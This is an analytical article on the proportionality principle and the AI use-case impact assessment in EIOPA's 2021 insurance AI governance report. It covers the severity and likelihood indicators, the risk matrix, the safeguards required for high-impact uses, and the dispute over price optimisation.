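# The proportionality principle and AI use-case impact assessment of EIOPA's digital ethics group

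## The expert group and its principle of proportionality

The principle of proportionality is the first of six principles for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in insurance that a European expert group published in June 2021. Under this principle, an insurance firm should estimate how much harm an AI application could do, to consumers or to the firm itself, and match its safeguards to that estimate. A system that sets health insurance premiums would therefore need far more explanation, human checking and record keeping than a program that files incoming letters. EIOPA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021) sets out the principle in three parts. The firm first carries out an "AI use case impact assessment" to determine which governance measures the application needs. Both the assessment and the measures should be proportionate to the potential impact. The firm then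 judges whether the measures, taken together, are enough for an ethical and trustworthy use of AI.

An AI use case is one application of AI to one insurance task, such as pricing motor policies or sorting claims. Governance measures are the safeguards applied to it: explainability, human oversight, data checks, record keeping and performance testing. "Insurance firms" means insurers and intermediaries such as brokers. The group took its definition of AI from the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act. It also wanted the guidance to cover other forms of big data analytics, so a firm gains little by arguing that its statistical model is not AI. The report does not cover social insurance.

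### EIOPA and the group it convened

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is an EU body in Frankfurt, founded under a 2010 regulation. It coordinates the national authorities that supervise insurers, and much of its guidance is for them rather than for firms. EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance*, for example, explain to national supervisors how to apply EU insurance law.

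The Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics in insurance grew out of a review of big data analytics in motor and health insurance that EIOPA published in spring 2019. In its call for candidates that July, EIOPA (2019) explained that some of the risks it had found already existed but were now larger in scale, and it singled out the fair use of data and the accuracy and explainability of AI tools. It wanted people from several disciplines because the technology was complex and might affect society deeply. The group later said that this range of disciplines was also needed because the problems involve trade-offs that go beyond regulation and supervision.

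In 2018, 31% of the insurers in EIOPA's review were using AI and another 24% were testing it at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) found that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. In its newest survey, which covers only generative AI, EIOPA (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using it, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage.

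EIOPA (2019) set up the group on 17 September 2019 and asked it for principles of "digital responsibility" covering new business models, technologies and data sources, with particular attention to pricing and underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to insure someone). The members later narrowed the subject to AI, partly to align with work under way at the Commission.

The published report names 40 members, and none of the affiliations it lists is a supervisory authority. According to those affiliations, thirteen members worked for insurers or pension companies, including AXA, Aviva and Zurich, and one worked for the broker Marsh. Seven came from universities. Five came from organisations that represent consumers and savers or campaign for financial inclusion, such as BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer associations. Three represented actuarial associations, and the remaining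 eleven included consultants, a lawyer, a member from the aircraft maker Airbus and one from a Finnish trade union.

These labels slightly understate the industry's presence. EIOPA's 2019 list places the trade union's member, Liisa Halme, under the insurer If P&C and Lutz Wilhelmy, one of the three chairs, under the reinsurer Swiss Re. By 2021, Wilhelmy and a second chair, Esko Kivisaari, represented the Actuarial Association of Europe. The third chair, Pedro Écija Serrano, worked at the advisory firm Grant Thornton. Kivisaari and Écija Serrano also joined a later group on data use, which EIOPA set up in February 2025 (EIOPA, 2025).

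When EIOPA (2021) published the report, it described the guidance as "non-binding and illustrative", and a disclaimer at the front states that the report's views do not necessarily represent EIOPA's position. The group's members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every sentence. The report seldom shows disagreement, though it notes at one point that some participants doubted whether voluntary corporate ethics would be enough to solve problems of market structure and distorted competition.

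Existing law binds firms whatever rating a use case receives. The group insisted that even a use case that needs little explainability falls under every applicable rule on data and technology, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). EIOPA welcomed the findings as a starting point for possible supervisory initiatives, and in August 2025 it issued national supervisors an Opinion on AI governance.

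### Six principles and an older list of seven

The insurance group based its six principles on seven requirements for AI in any sector. Another expert group, which advised the Commission, had presented these requirements in April 2019 in the guidelines described in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The table outlines each insurance principle and shows the requirement that the group matched to it.

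| Principle for insurance (2021) | What it asks of the firm | Requirement in the Commission's guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Match the safeguards to the potential impact of the use case | None |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Balance the interests of everyone affected, and monitor and reduce bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; partly societal and environmental well-being |
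| Transparency and explainability | Fit explanations to the use case and the recipient, and make consumers aware when they are dealing with AI | Transparency; partly accountability |
| Human oversight | Give staff clear roles and training throughout the system's life | Human agency and oversight |
| Data governance and record keeping | Use accurate, complete and appropriate data, and keep records that allow an audit | Privacy and data governance; partly accountability |
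| Robustness and performance | Use systems fit for their purpose, monitor them and secure them against attack | Technical robustness and safety |

Five of the six principles have a close counterpart in the older list, and the sixth, proportionality, has none. The group included societal concerns under fairness and covered accountability under transparency and record keeping. It left out the environment because the report's scope was already ambitious.

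The group says it added the principle because of "the wide number of AI use cases in insurance". Its survey of the business describes insurers using AI to design products, price them from driving data, target advertisements, answer customers through chatbots, suggest healthier habits, estimate repair costs from photographs and score claims for fraud. Depending on the use, a mistake might waste ten minutes of a clerk's time or leave a family without cover.

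The variety of AI uses cannot fully explain the insurance group's principle of proportionality, since the Commission's guidelines apply to every sector and so to an even wider range of uses. The group also made a long set of detailed recommendations and meant several of them only for use cases with a higher impact, so it needed a rule for deciding which those were. Proportionality was already well established in European insurance law, which gave the group a model.

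### From the firm to the single use case

That model is Solvency II, the 2009 directive that is the EU's main law on insurers. Article 41 requires every insurer and reinsurer to have an effective system of governance. Its second paragraph, which EIOPA's *General governance requirements* reproduces, adds that the system must be "proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the operations" of the firm. Proportionality here depends on the firm as a whole, so a regional insurer with a few simple products can have a lighter structure than a multinational group.

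EIOPA's expert group cited this paragraph, said that it also applies to AI, and argued that use cases differ in their impact, so the measures around them should differ too. The group presents this as an application of the existing rule, but it extends the rule considerably. The test now applies to a single use of AI, and the criterion is the harm that this use could do. Nature, scale and complexity describe a business, and we can learn little from them about what happens to a customer when a particular model goes wrong.

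The results can differ sharply from those of the firm-level test. A very large insurer needs few measures for a simple program that automates a back-office routine, the group's own example of low impact, while a small health insurer may need many for a model that determines who can afford cover. Size still matters indirectly, through factors such as the number of consumers affected and the money at stake. The extension also covers brokers and other intermediaries, to whom Article 41(2) does not apply.

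EU legislators have since developed proportionality further at the level of the firm. Their 2025 amendments to Solvency II, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leave Article 41(2) unchanged and add concessions for "small and non-complex" insurers. For example, these insurers may normally review their written governance policies every five years instead of every year. According to the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2025), member states have until 29 January 2027 to bring the changes into national law. The concessions concern the general organisation of the company, so an insurer could qualify for lighter governance as a firm and still run a use case that belongs at the top of the expert group's scale. Under the group's principle, a firm cannot use its small size to justify leaving a powerful pricing model unchecked.

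### Assess, act, assess again

The group divided the work into three steps, the first of which is the impact assessment. The firm names a responsible person or committee, who considers what would follow if the system produced wrong results and documents the answer. The group had two kinds of consequence in mind. Prudential consequences threaten the firm's finances, as when a model misjudges risks and so sets the wrong premiums. Conduct consequences affect customers, as when an undetected bias puts one group of them at a disadvantage. The firm then rates the risk as low, medium or high, based on the severity and likelihood of the possible harm.

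In the second step, the firm puts governance measures in place throughout the system's life. All else being equal, a higher impact calls for stronger measures, but the rating does not determine which ones. The group saw no straightforward link between high impact and a high need for explainability, because human oversight, sound data management or thorough performance testing can sometimes make up for a model that is hard to explain. Two insurers with the same rating may therefore choose different combinations of measures, and the group expressly defended their freedom to do so.

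That freedom makes the third step necessary. Once the measures are in operation, the firm reassesses the risks and decides whether the "mix" is sufficient. The first assessment covers what risk managers call inherent risk, since the firm rates likelihood as if no adequate safeguards existed, while the second covers residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Without the second assessment, a firm could choose its measures according to the rating and never learn whether they work.

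The group wanted the impact assessment itself to be proportionate, so that use cases "likely to have a low impact" receive a less thorough examination. This creates a complication, because a firm must have some idea of a use case's impact before assessing it.

In most cases this circle is harmless. Doctors in an emergency department sort patients before examining them. Similarly, the GDPR requires a full data protection impact assessment only where an organisation's processing of personal data is likely to result in a high risk, which the organisation has to judge beforehand. For a program that routes internal mail, or a model that sets premiums for a whole motor portfolio, a few minutes' thought will give the right answer. If a firm's estimate turns out too high, it loses only some working time on a more thorough assessment than it needed.

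An estimate that is too low is harder to correct, because it leads to a short examination that may miss the facts that would reveal the mistake. Discrimination is an obvious example. The group warned that complex algorithms can "reconstruct" protected characteristics, such as ethnic origin, that nobody included in the training data. A marketing model that looks harmless might still steer offers away from a minority, and only someone who studied its results closely would notice. The firm also makes the first estimate itself, and a low one saves it work. In its chapter on the assessment, the group offered no separate test for this estimate, only the standard of what a firm can reasonably expect, but it asked firms to document the assessment. A supervisor or auditor could use that record to check the first estimate, provided the firm wrote down why it expected a low impact as well as the rating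 it reached.

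## How the assessment rates an AI use case

EIOPA's expert group proposed three levels (low, medium and high) for both severity and likelihood, but let firms define more. It also listed 17 indicators for firms to consider. Six concern the severity of harm to consumers, four concern the severity of harm to the firm, and seven concern the likelihood of failure. The firm rates each indicator, then judges overall severity and overall likelihood.

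### Indicators of severity

| Harm to | Indicator | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Number affected | Directly affects a high number of consumers | Directly affects a reduced number of consumers | Affects no consumers directly, or only a very limited number |
| Consumers | Interaction and interests | Deals directly with consumers, or affects essential interests such as money, health or legal rights | Has a moderate effect on those interests, or on rights and duties under the contract | Back-office work with no material effect on consumers |
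| Consumers | Vulnerable consumers | Could harm people who are, for example, old, poor or less educated | Unlikely to affect them significantly | Could benefit them |
| Consumers | Human autonomy | Influences behaviour in ways that consumers may not notice and that could work against their interests | Influences behaviour openly and probably for the consumer's good | No significant influence |
| Consumers | Discrimination | Large, new and imbalanced datasets, data that reflect past discrimination, or complex algorithms that can reconstruct protected characteristics | Mostly familiar data with some bias removed, and complex algorithms with supporting governance measures | Simple, explainable algorithms and small, balanced datasets that the firm knows well |
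| Consumers | Line of business | Essential or mandatory insurance, such as motor, health or household | Neither essential nor mandatory, but important to certain groups, such as travel insurance | Small lines that are neither essential nor mandatory, such as mobile-phone insurance or extended guarantees for appliances |
| Firm | Business continuity | Failure could disrupt core business, such as issuing policies or managing claims | A workaround can keep core business going for a short time | Failure leaves core business untouched |
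| Firm | Finance | Material effect on financial commitments, for example on solvency ratios | Short-term effect that an improvement plan can limit | No material effect |
| Firm | Law | Breach that could bring the heaviest sanctions, criminal liability or major civil liability | Breach that could bring lighter sanctions or civil liability | No breach, or one with little or no effect |
| Firm | Reputation | Probable coverage in the mass media | Probable coverage in the specialist press | Damage unlikely |

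Some of these ratings require local knowledge because the same product can deserve different ratings in different parts of the EU. In some countries, for example, people need home insurance before they can rent or buy a home, and private health cover matters less where social security is strong.

The group also wanted firms to consider people who never became customers because an insurer rejected them or quoted a premium they could not afford. None of the indicators refers to these people, so a firm could overlook them by counting only its policyholders.

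On the scale for vulnerable consumers, a low rating oddly requires a possible benefit to them, so a program that has nothing to do with them rates medium.

### Indicators of likelihood

These seven indicators concern the chance that a use case fails, leaving safeguards aside.

| Indicator | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Scores risks, manages fraud, or profiles consumers from external databases or online behaviour | Makes recommendations from consumers' preferences, with their consent | No evaluation or scoring |
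| Automated decisions | The machine makes decisions autonomously on the firm's behalf | The machine gives recommendations to humans, who decide | The machine has no part in decision-making |
| Systematic monitoring | Collects data without consumers' awareness | Collects data with consent, as in a connected car | No systematic monitoring |
| Model complexity and combined datasets | Many variables, interacting factors or uncertain predictions | (blank) | Simple models with few variables |
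| Novelty | Carries out a new process, such as a new product | Applies new rules to an existing process, such as a new way of scoring risk | Automates an existing process without new rules |
| Type and amount of data | Special categories such as health data, criminal records, likely proxies for either, sensitive internal data, or data new to the firm that it will process on a massive scale | Other personal data, or data the firm already holds but has not processed on a massive scale | Non-personal data, or data outside the other categories |
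| Outsourcing | Mainly external data whose collection and handling the firm cannot check | A mix of internal and external data | Only internal data |

The group explained how complexity, novelty and outsourcing can lead to failure. Nobody can test a highly complex model exhaustively, a new process has no track record, and a firm has little control over the quality of outside data.

The link is much weaker for scoring and monitoring. The group called scoring riskier "from an ethics perspective", which doesn't mean it is more likely to fail. A firm that gathers data without its customers' knowledge may wrong them even if its system works reliably. Including automated decisions in the table is easier to justify, because no employee can catch an error before it reaches the customer.

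### Where the indicators come from

These oddities come from the group's sources. For harm to consumers, the group closely followed the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (WP 248, 2017). These guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities explain the GDPR's impact assessments.

The guidelines contain nine criteria that an organisation uses to decide whether it needs an assessment. It usually needs one if its processing meets two criteria, and sometimes one criterion is enough. An online magazine that emails the same daily digest to a long list of subscribers meets one criterion, large scale, and probably needs no assessment. An employer that systematically monitors its staff's internet use meets two, because employees count as vulnerable in relation to their employer, and probably needs one. The organisation estimates likelihood and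 severity only in the assessment itself, separately for each risk, such as someone gaining unlawful access to the data.

EIOPA's group turned most of these criteria into indicators of likelihood, including scoring, automated decisions, monitoring, sensitive data and new technology. It placed vulnerable people under severity and split large scale into the number of consumers and the amount of data. It also added model complexity and outsourcing.

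The Article 29 Working Party regarded its criteria as signs of high risk, and considered high risk more likely when more of them applied. Risk in this sense already includes severity, so a firm that uses the criteria to measure likelihood alone, and then combines the result with severity, counts part of the severity twice. The firm may also misjudge the chance of failure, since a simple, well-tested model that scores people can be more reliable than a new chatbot that doesn't.

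The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, still separates the two tasks. In the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), the nine criteria are boxes to tick under the reasons for conducting an assessment. The organisation completing the template lists its risks in a later part and rates the likelihood and severity of each. The EDPB invited comments on this draft until 9 June 2026.

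The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), which accompanies the draft, also separates harm caused by a malfunction or an attack from harm that occurs even when everything works as designed. The insurance group's definition of likelihood covers only failure. Yet a pricing model can hurt customers even when it works as intended, for instance by finding those who are unlikely to switch insurer and charging them more. Scoring and monitoring may be on the group's list because they signal this kind of harm, in which case they do not measure the chance of failure.

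To assess harm to the firm, the group used the own risk and solvency assessment, in which insurers regularly examine their risks and capital needs under Solvency II. It wanted brokers and other intermediaries to consider the same risks when they use AI.

The discrimination indicator reflects a 2020 recommendation by the Commission's expert group on AI that organisations assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. EIOPA's group considered non-discrimination and diversity the most relevant of these concerns for insurance.

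Data protection assessments cover risks to the people whose data an organisation holds, while solvency assessments cover risks to the insurer. The group combined both in a single rating, so a supervisor cannot tell from "high risk" alone who could be harmed. The group recognised this and asked firms to adapt their safeguards to whoever bears the impact.

### The risk matrix

Once the firm has settled on a level of severity and a level of likelihood, it reads the risk from EIOPA's matrix.

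| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| **Medium likelihood** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| **Low likelihood** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the matrix is equivalent to adding severity and likelihood. A total of 2 or 3 is low risk, 4 is medium, and 5 or 6 is high. Multiplying them gives the same rating in all nine cells, with 1 or 2 as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. The matrix therefore also fits the formula that the EDPB describes as standard, likelihood times severity.

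The group's matrix gives severity and likelihood equal weight, so a severe but unlikely harm gets the same medium rating as a minor but likely one. A use case with low likelihood can never be rated above medium, whereas the EDPB warns in its template that a risk with extremely serious consequences may be unacceptable however rarely the event occurs. A firm may overrule the matrix by deciding that one indicator is enough to make a use case high risk, but the group did not explain when a firm should do so.

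The two scales also overlap, because a single property of a model can raise the use case's rating on both. For example, a complex algorithm can raise the discrimination indicator, which belongs to severity, and the complexity indicator, which belongs to likelihood.

### Three illustrative ratings

The following ratings are illustrations that apply the group's definitions to imaginary insurers.

A large insurer sets its motor premiums from data on how each customer drives. Severity is high because motor insurance is mandatory, the system directly affects a great many people and what they pay, and a failure could stop the firm from issuing policies. The system also scores risks, sets premiums without a human decision and uses many interacting variables, which all point to a high likelihood. Two indicators are milder, because drivers consent to the monitoring and the firm is only applying a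 new method to an existing process. Even if the insurer gave these two a great deal of weight, the use case would still be high risk, since high severity with medium likelihood is also rated high risk. The AI Act's high-risk category covers pricing for life and health insurance, as EIOPA notes in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), but not for motor insurance.

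Another insurer uses a simple program to forward incoming letters to the right department. The program follows fixed rules, automates an existing process and decides nothing about customers, and staff can sort the letters by hand if it breaks down. Both severity and likelihood are low, so the risk is low. Some indicators are still rated higher. The use of personal data is rated medium because the letters contain it, and the line of business is rated high if the firm sells motor insurance, because that product is mandatory. The assessor has to recognise that this has little bearing on how dangerous a misdirected letter is.

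The outcome is less clear for an insurer that settles mobile-phone claims with no human involvement. Customers upload photographs of the damage, and the system pays or refuses the claim. Likelihood is high because the system decides alone, checks for fraud and relies on a complex model to interpret the images. Severity could be low or high. Mobile-phone cover is the group's own example of a minor line of business, but the insurer may have hundreds of thousands of such customers, and a fault could lead to thousands of wrongful refusals. The method allows the insurer to give most weight to the line of business, which makes severity low and the overall risk medium, or to the number of customers, which makes both high.

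### Judgement, weights and gaps

The group deliberately accepted such differences because it wanted the overall rating to be based on judgement. It left each firm to decide "in a responsible manner" how much each indicator should count. A firm might, for example, consider harm to vulnerable consumers more important than harm to its own reputation. The group's chairs wrote more generally in their foreword that attempts to formalise ethics had failed, so no algorithm could always find the right answer.

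The examples give this some support. If the highest indicator always determined the rating, the letter-sorting program would be high risk at any motor insurer. If firms averaged the indicators, a dozen harmless ones could offset one grave danger.

But judgement also makes the rating easy to manipulate. A firm that wants a medium rating for its phone claims can choose weights that produce one. The rule that one indicator may suffice does not prevent this, because it allows a firm to choose a higher rating but does not require it to. Firms also carry out their own data protection assessments, but an authority can penalise them for a bad one. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under the GDPR article on these assessments. The insurance group's guidance carries no comparable penalty.

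A firm could keep the benefits of judgement but limit the room for manipulation by fixing its weights before it rates any use case. The EDPB similarly says that organisations may choose their own method but should explain what their levels mean, how they rank risks and which risks they accept.

Another weakness, largely separate from the choice between judgement and a formula, is that the group never stated how many consumers make a "high number", or whether a firm should count people or percentages. For example, 20,000 customers might be a small insurer's whole portfolio but only 1% of a large insurer's. The Working Party set no threshold for large-scale processing either, but it told organisations to consider the number of people, either as a figure or as a proportion of the relevant population, along with the volume of data and the duration and geographical extent of the processing.

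The missing medium level for model complexity looks like an editing error, but it forces firms to invent a definition for the many pricing models that are neither simple nor highly complex. The outsourcing indicator has a similar gap. The group meant it to include AI applications from outside suppliers, yet all three levels refer only to data. Under a literal reading, an insurer that buys a finished model and runs it on its own data receives a low rating, even if the supplier refuses to reveal how the model works.

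A more serious problem is that safeguards affect the likelihood rating, although they should play no part in it. Automated decisions rate medium when a human makes the final decision, which is already a form of human oversight. The medium level for discrimination also presupposes measures such as human oversight, explainability tools or monitoring of outcomes. A firm could lower its rating because it plans a safeguard, then conclude from the lower rating that it needs few safeguards. It could then count the same safeguard again when it reassesses the remaining risk.

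Data protection authorities have used two conventions that ensure each safeguard lowers the rating no more than once. The Working Party wanted organisations to apply its nine criteria regardless of the measures they planned. The EDPB includes the measures in the original plan when it defines the initial risk, and considers only additional measures when it defines the remaining risk.

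## How the rating shapes the other five principles

A firm that has rated a use case must still decide which safeguards to apply, and EIOPA's expert group did not specify measures for each rating. In its chapters on the other five principles, the group made extra demands for "high-impact" use cases, those at the top of the scale, but said little about what a medium rating requires. It gave an example covering all three levels only for the approval of new systems.

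### What a high rating adds

High-impact use cases face slightly stricter fairness requirements. Every firm should make reasonable efforts to remove bias from its training data, for instance by deleting protected characteristics such as ethnic origin and the variables that closely track them. The group doubted that this would be enough for high-impact use cases, because a complex model may reconstruct the deleted information. It suggested using a simpler, explainable model or checking the results with a fairness metric, a statistical test of whether a model treats groups or individuals alike.

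The group described five such metrics, which can contradict one another, and left the choice between them to the firm. Demographic parity requires a model to give every group the favourable outcome at the same rate. Individual fairness requires it to treat similar people similarly, so that customers with the same risk pay the same premium. If young drivers have more accidents than older ones, a model that charges strictly by risk will offer a low premium to a smaller share of them, so it will satisfy individual fairness but not demographic parity.

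Group metrics also require a firm to know who belongs to which group, but insurers don't normally collect data on ethnicity or religion. Some insurers estimate the effects from census figures for each postcode. The digital ethics group found this useful for observation but advised against turning it into a rule, since vulnerable people who live in well-off areas could lose out.

The group was firmer on explainability. In high-impact use cases, a firm should be able to explain sufficiently how the model reaches its decisions, even if this means the model performs somewhat worse. A person can follow a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about the customer, whereas a neural network may predict more accurately but is much harder to interpret. Firms that choose an opaque model can add tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how each input influenced a result. The group warned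 that these tools may create a false sense of certainty. SHAP's sampling method assumes that the inputs are independent, which they often are not, and a small change in LIME's settings can produce a very different explanation.

A high rating also brings stricter performance requirements, which may conflict with the preference for explainable models. The group stated both demands in its chapter on robustness without discussing whether they conflict. They are compatible if the performance requirement is a minimum, so that a firm rejects models that are too inaccurate and then picks one it can explain from the rest. The group gave no figures for the minimum. It reasoned that a pricing model for a small, new line of business can be less accurate than one for most of the firm's portfolio, where serious mispricing could threaten solvency.

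Before using a high-impact system, the firm should run scenario analyses and stress tests to see how the model behaves under unusual or extreme conditions. It should also have a fallback plan, such as switching to a procedure with fixed rules if the model fails or someone attacks it.

For data and record keeping, the group listed eleven kinds of record that a firm should keep on a high-impact system. They include the reasons for using AI, the responsibilities of the staff involved, the preparation of the data, the choice of algorithm, the security measures and the impact assessment. The most demanding item covers the code, the training data and all the training settings, including random seeds. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices during training. Without it, an auditor who retrains the model on the same data may get a slightly different model and be unable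 to reproduce a decision that a customer disputes.

The group then weakened this requirement. If keeping the training data and settings proves "too burdensome", a firm may use other measures that keep the model auditable and the firm accountable. The group did not define "too burdensome" and left the firm to judge.

For human oversight, the group illustrated who might take part in the development of a new system at each level of impact.

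| Role | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management board | Approval | Information | Information |
| Head of IT | Approval | Approval | Information |
| Developers | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| AI or data officer | Approval | Approval | Consultation |
| Compliance | Approval | Consultation | Consultation |
| Data protection officer | Consultation | Consultation | Consultation |
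| Risk management | Consultation | Consultation | Information |
| Actuarial function | Consultation | Consultation | Information |
| Internal audit | Information | Information | Information |

The number of approvals falls from five to three to one as the rating drops. At the lowest level, only the developers approve the system, so they approve their own work. The step from high to medium matters most, because the board then only receives information and the compliance department only gives advice. The group suggested that an AI officer, a data protection officer, a data committee or the system's users could carry out the impact assessment. Whoever carries it out also decides, in effect, whether the board must approve the system. A project team that fears a refusal therefore has a reason to argue for a medium rating. The table is only an example, however, and a firm could guard against this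 by having the board or the compliance department confirm ratings just below the top level.

### When one safeguard can replace another

A high rating does not oblige a firm to apply every safeguard at full strength, since other measures can sometimes make up for an opaque model. The group allowed opaque models where their economic benefits clearly exceed the risks, or where no alternative exists, as in image and speech recognition. The firm should then strengthen human oversight and data management. Conversely, a firm that builds and updates its models automatically, with little human involvement, should make them more explainable.

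The group's example shows where substitution fails. Suppose an insurer trains a fraud model on past claims data that are biased against an ethnic minority. The model flags claims from that minority more often, and the insurer's loss adjusters examine them more closely. Even if a conscientious adjuster clears every innocent claimant, members of the minority will still face more investigations than other customers. The adjuster can't see this pattern when reviewing claims one at a time.

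The problem can also grow, because adjusters will find more fraud in the group they investigate most. If the insurer trains its next model on their findings, the data will seem to confirm the original bias. For such cases the group called for sound data management and statistical tests for discrimination, in addition to human review. One safeguard can replace another only if it detects the same kind of failure. A reviewer can catch a misread invoice or an absurd repair estimate, but finding a systematic bias requires comparing results across groups of customers.

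This makes the final check of the whole combination of measures important. For a high-impact system, the firm should record how its measures address the risks identified in the impact assessment. The group set no pass mark and required no outside approval, so the firm that wants to use the system also decides whether it is safe enough. Internal auditors should test the firm's management of AI risks, and supervisors are entitled to comprehensive information, including trade secrets, but a supervisor might not look at the file until customers have complained. The check would be more rigorous if the firm listed each way the system could fail and the safeguard that would detect it. An insurer that did this for the biased fraud model would see that human review was its only safeguard against discrimination and that it needed another.

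### Four uses compared

The group applied these ideas to several parts of the insurance business. The table summarises its advice on four of them.

| Use case | Explainability | Human role | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing and underwriting | High: customers learn the main factors behind their premium, and supervisors can check that the method is sound | Experts test and monitor the model but generally leave individual prices alone | Full records, limits on automatic changes, and a fall-back if the firm has to withdraw the model |
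| Fraud detection | Can be low, and customers may receive few details | Staff investigate before the firm concludes that there was fraud | Training data as free of bias as possible, fairness tests and a means of redress |
| Claims handling with image or text recognition | Can be low where no practical alternative exists | Staff review larger or more sensitive claims and watch new systems closely | Checks on image quality, and information for customers about the level of automation |
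| Sales recommendations | Can be low | The customer decides whether to buy | Lawful data, a suitable target market, and offers that reflect need rather than likelihood of buying |

The group treated pricing and underwriting as high-impact in general, without applying its indicators to particular products. It also insisted on explainability in pricing because customers with similar risks should pay similar premiums, and an employee who adjusted individual prices could make the results less fair. Human review of each decision therefore cannot compensate for an opaque pricing model the way it can in claims handling, so the firm has to be able to explain the model itself.

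In claims handling, the level of oversight can vary within a single use case. An insurer might let a system settle small motor claims but send a claim to an employee if it exceeds a certain sum or involves a vulnerable customer, suspected fraud or someone left without a car. This is more precise than using a single rating for everything from a cracked mirror to a wrecked car. The group also wanted extra safeguards when a system processes sensitive images, such as faces or human organs, and wanted insurers to tell customers whether they can ask for a human expert instead of sending a photograph.

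The group's argument for accepting less explainable models in sales recommendations is weaker. It reasoned that these models only suggest a product, which the customer is free to refuse. Yet it warned elsewhere that AI can exploit people's biases without their noticing, and it made this one of its indicators of severity. A customer who does not notice the influence is less able to check a recommendation than an independent reviewer would be. The group's other condition, that insurers should recommend products people are likely to need, protects customers more, although a firm can measure sales far more easily than need.

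Fraud detection is the hardest case to reconcile with the rating. Fraud management rates high on the scoring indicator. The type of data also rates high if the model uses criminal records, and the line of business rates high for motor or household insurance. Automation rates only medium when staff make the decision, but an insurer could hardly justify a low overall rating. The group still accepted low explainability, because the model is only used to prioritize claims for handlers to examine, and a person must investigate before the customer is affected.

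That reasoning holds for the accusation of fraud but not for the investigation. The group described an unjustified investigation as time-consuming and stressful, especially for someone who has just had an accident. A wrong score may therefore harm the customer even if the investigator eventually rejects it. The firm also gets credit for the investigator twice, first when the automation indicator is kept at medium and again when the opaque model is excused.

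The group's advice on this point also varied. In its chapter on explainability, it presented an explainable fraud score as an advantage that would help claims handlers work more effectively. In its chapter on fairness, it required fraud models to give investigators enough information to understand why a claim was flagged. The stricter version is more convincing, because investigators who do not know why a claim was flagged cannot tell when the reason is a bad one. It also fits the group's view that explanations should depend on who receives them. Customers may have to accept little detail, because a full explanation would help fraudsters avoid detection, but investigators need the reasons and supervisors should have access to everything. On this reading, someone in the firm must be able to explain the score, even if the customer is told little about it.

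### Duties at every level

Some duties, especially legal ones, stay the same whatever the rating. Under the European Court of Justice's 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, insurers may not use a customer's sex to calculate individual premiums, whether they sell health or travel insurance. The GDPR also limits firms to the personal data they need for a stated purpose.

The group added several minimum standards of its own, though these are not legally binding:

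- Firms should apply the same quality standards to data they buy as to data they collect, and check the data themselves instead of relying on a supplier's contractual promises.
- No model should classify a customer or a transaction as fraudulent without the involvement of staff, whether the person is applying for insurance or making a claim.
- Customers should know when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it is a chatbot that answers simple questions.

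The rating still has some influence on purchased data, because the group advised firms to avoid outside data in high-impact use cases if the supplier is not transparent enough about its assumptions and methods. Insurers remain responsible for finished AI systems they buy and should hold them to performance requirements similar to those for their own. This reduces the harm from the gap in the outsourcing indicator, which is meant to cover AI applications but describes its three levels only in terms of data. A firm that wrongly gives a purchased model a low rating must still understand how the model works and what its limitations are.

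The strictest part of the group's advice on price optimisation also applies regardless of the overall rating, because it depends on the line of business. In essential lines, such as motor, health and household insurance, the group advises firms to avoid models that estimate how much each customer is willing to pay and then charge as much as possible. This advice still applies if an insurer argues that its model is reliable and therefore only a medium risk.

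### The dispute over price optimisation

Price optimisation means adjusting a premium for reasons other than the customer's risk or the insurer's costs. A price-elasticity model estimates how a customer will react to a higher price. A churn model predicts who is likely to leave, and a lifetime-value model estimates what a customer will be worth to the insurer over the years. Some firms also look up what a competitor would charge the same person and set their price accordingly.

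The practice can hurt people who rarely compare offers, some of whom are old or poor. The group cited a British study in which one in three customers paying high premiums showed at least one sign of vulnerability. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that insurers often deliberately raised prices for customers who seemed unlikely to switch. It proposed that existing customers should pay no more at renewal than equivalent new customers buying through the same sales channel. Several American states had already prohibited or restricted pricing based on willingness to pay or on the likelihood of shopping around.

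Some members of the group opposed such rules. They argued that the freedom to conduct a business includes the freedom to offer discounts, and that comparing prices with competitors is a normal part of competition. They also argued that offering a discount to a customer who might leave makes economic sense, because insurers need large portfolios to work efficiently and winning a new customer is expensive. The report does not name these members or give their number. *Creating ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence and big data analytics customers* (Mullins, Holland and Cunneen, 2021) describes a wider division between members who feared that regulation would damage innovation and members who preferred a precautionary approach. Mullins and Holland both belonged to the group.

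The group settled on what it called a possible "balanced solution". In essential lines of insurance, insurers should avoid price-elasticity models and individual price comparisons used to maximise the premium, both for new customers and at renewal. They may still use churn models, lifetime-value models and targeted marketing if they make reasonable efforts not to disproportionately disadvantage vulnerable customers. They should not use churn models to raise premiums for loyal customers, and should increase prices at renewal only because of higher risks or costs.

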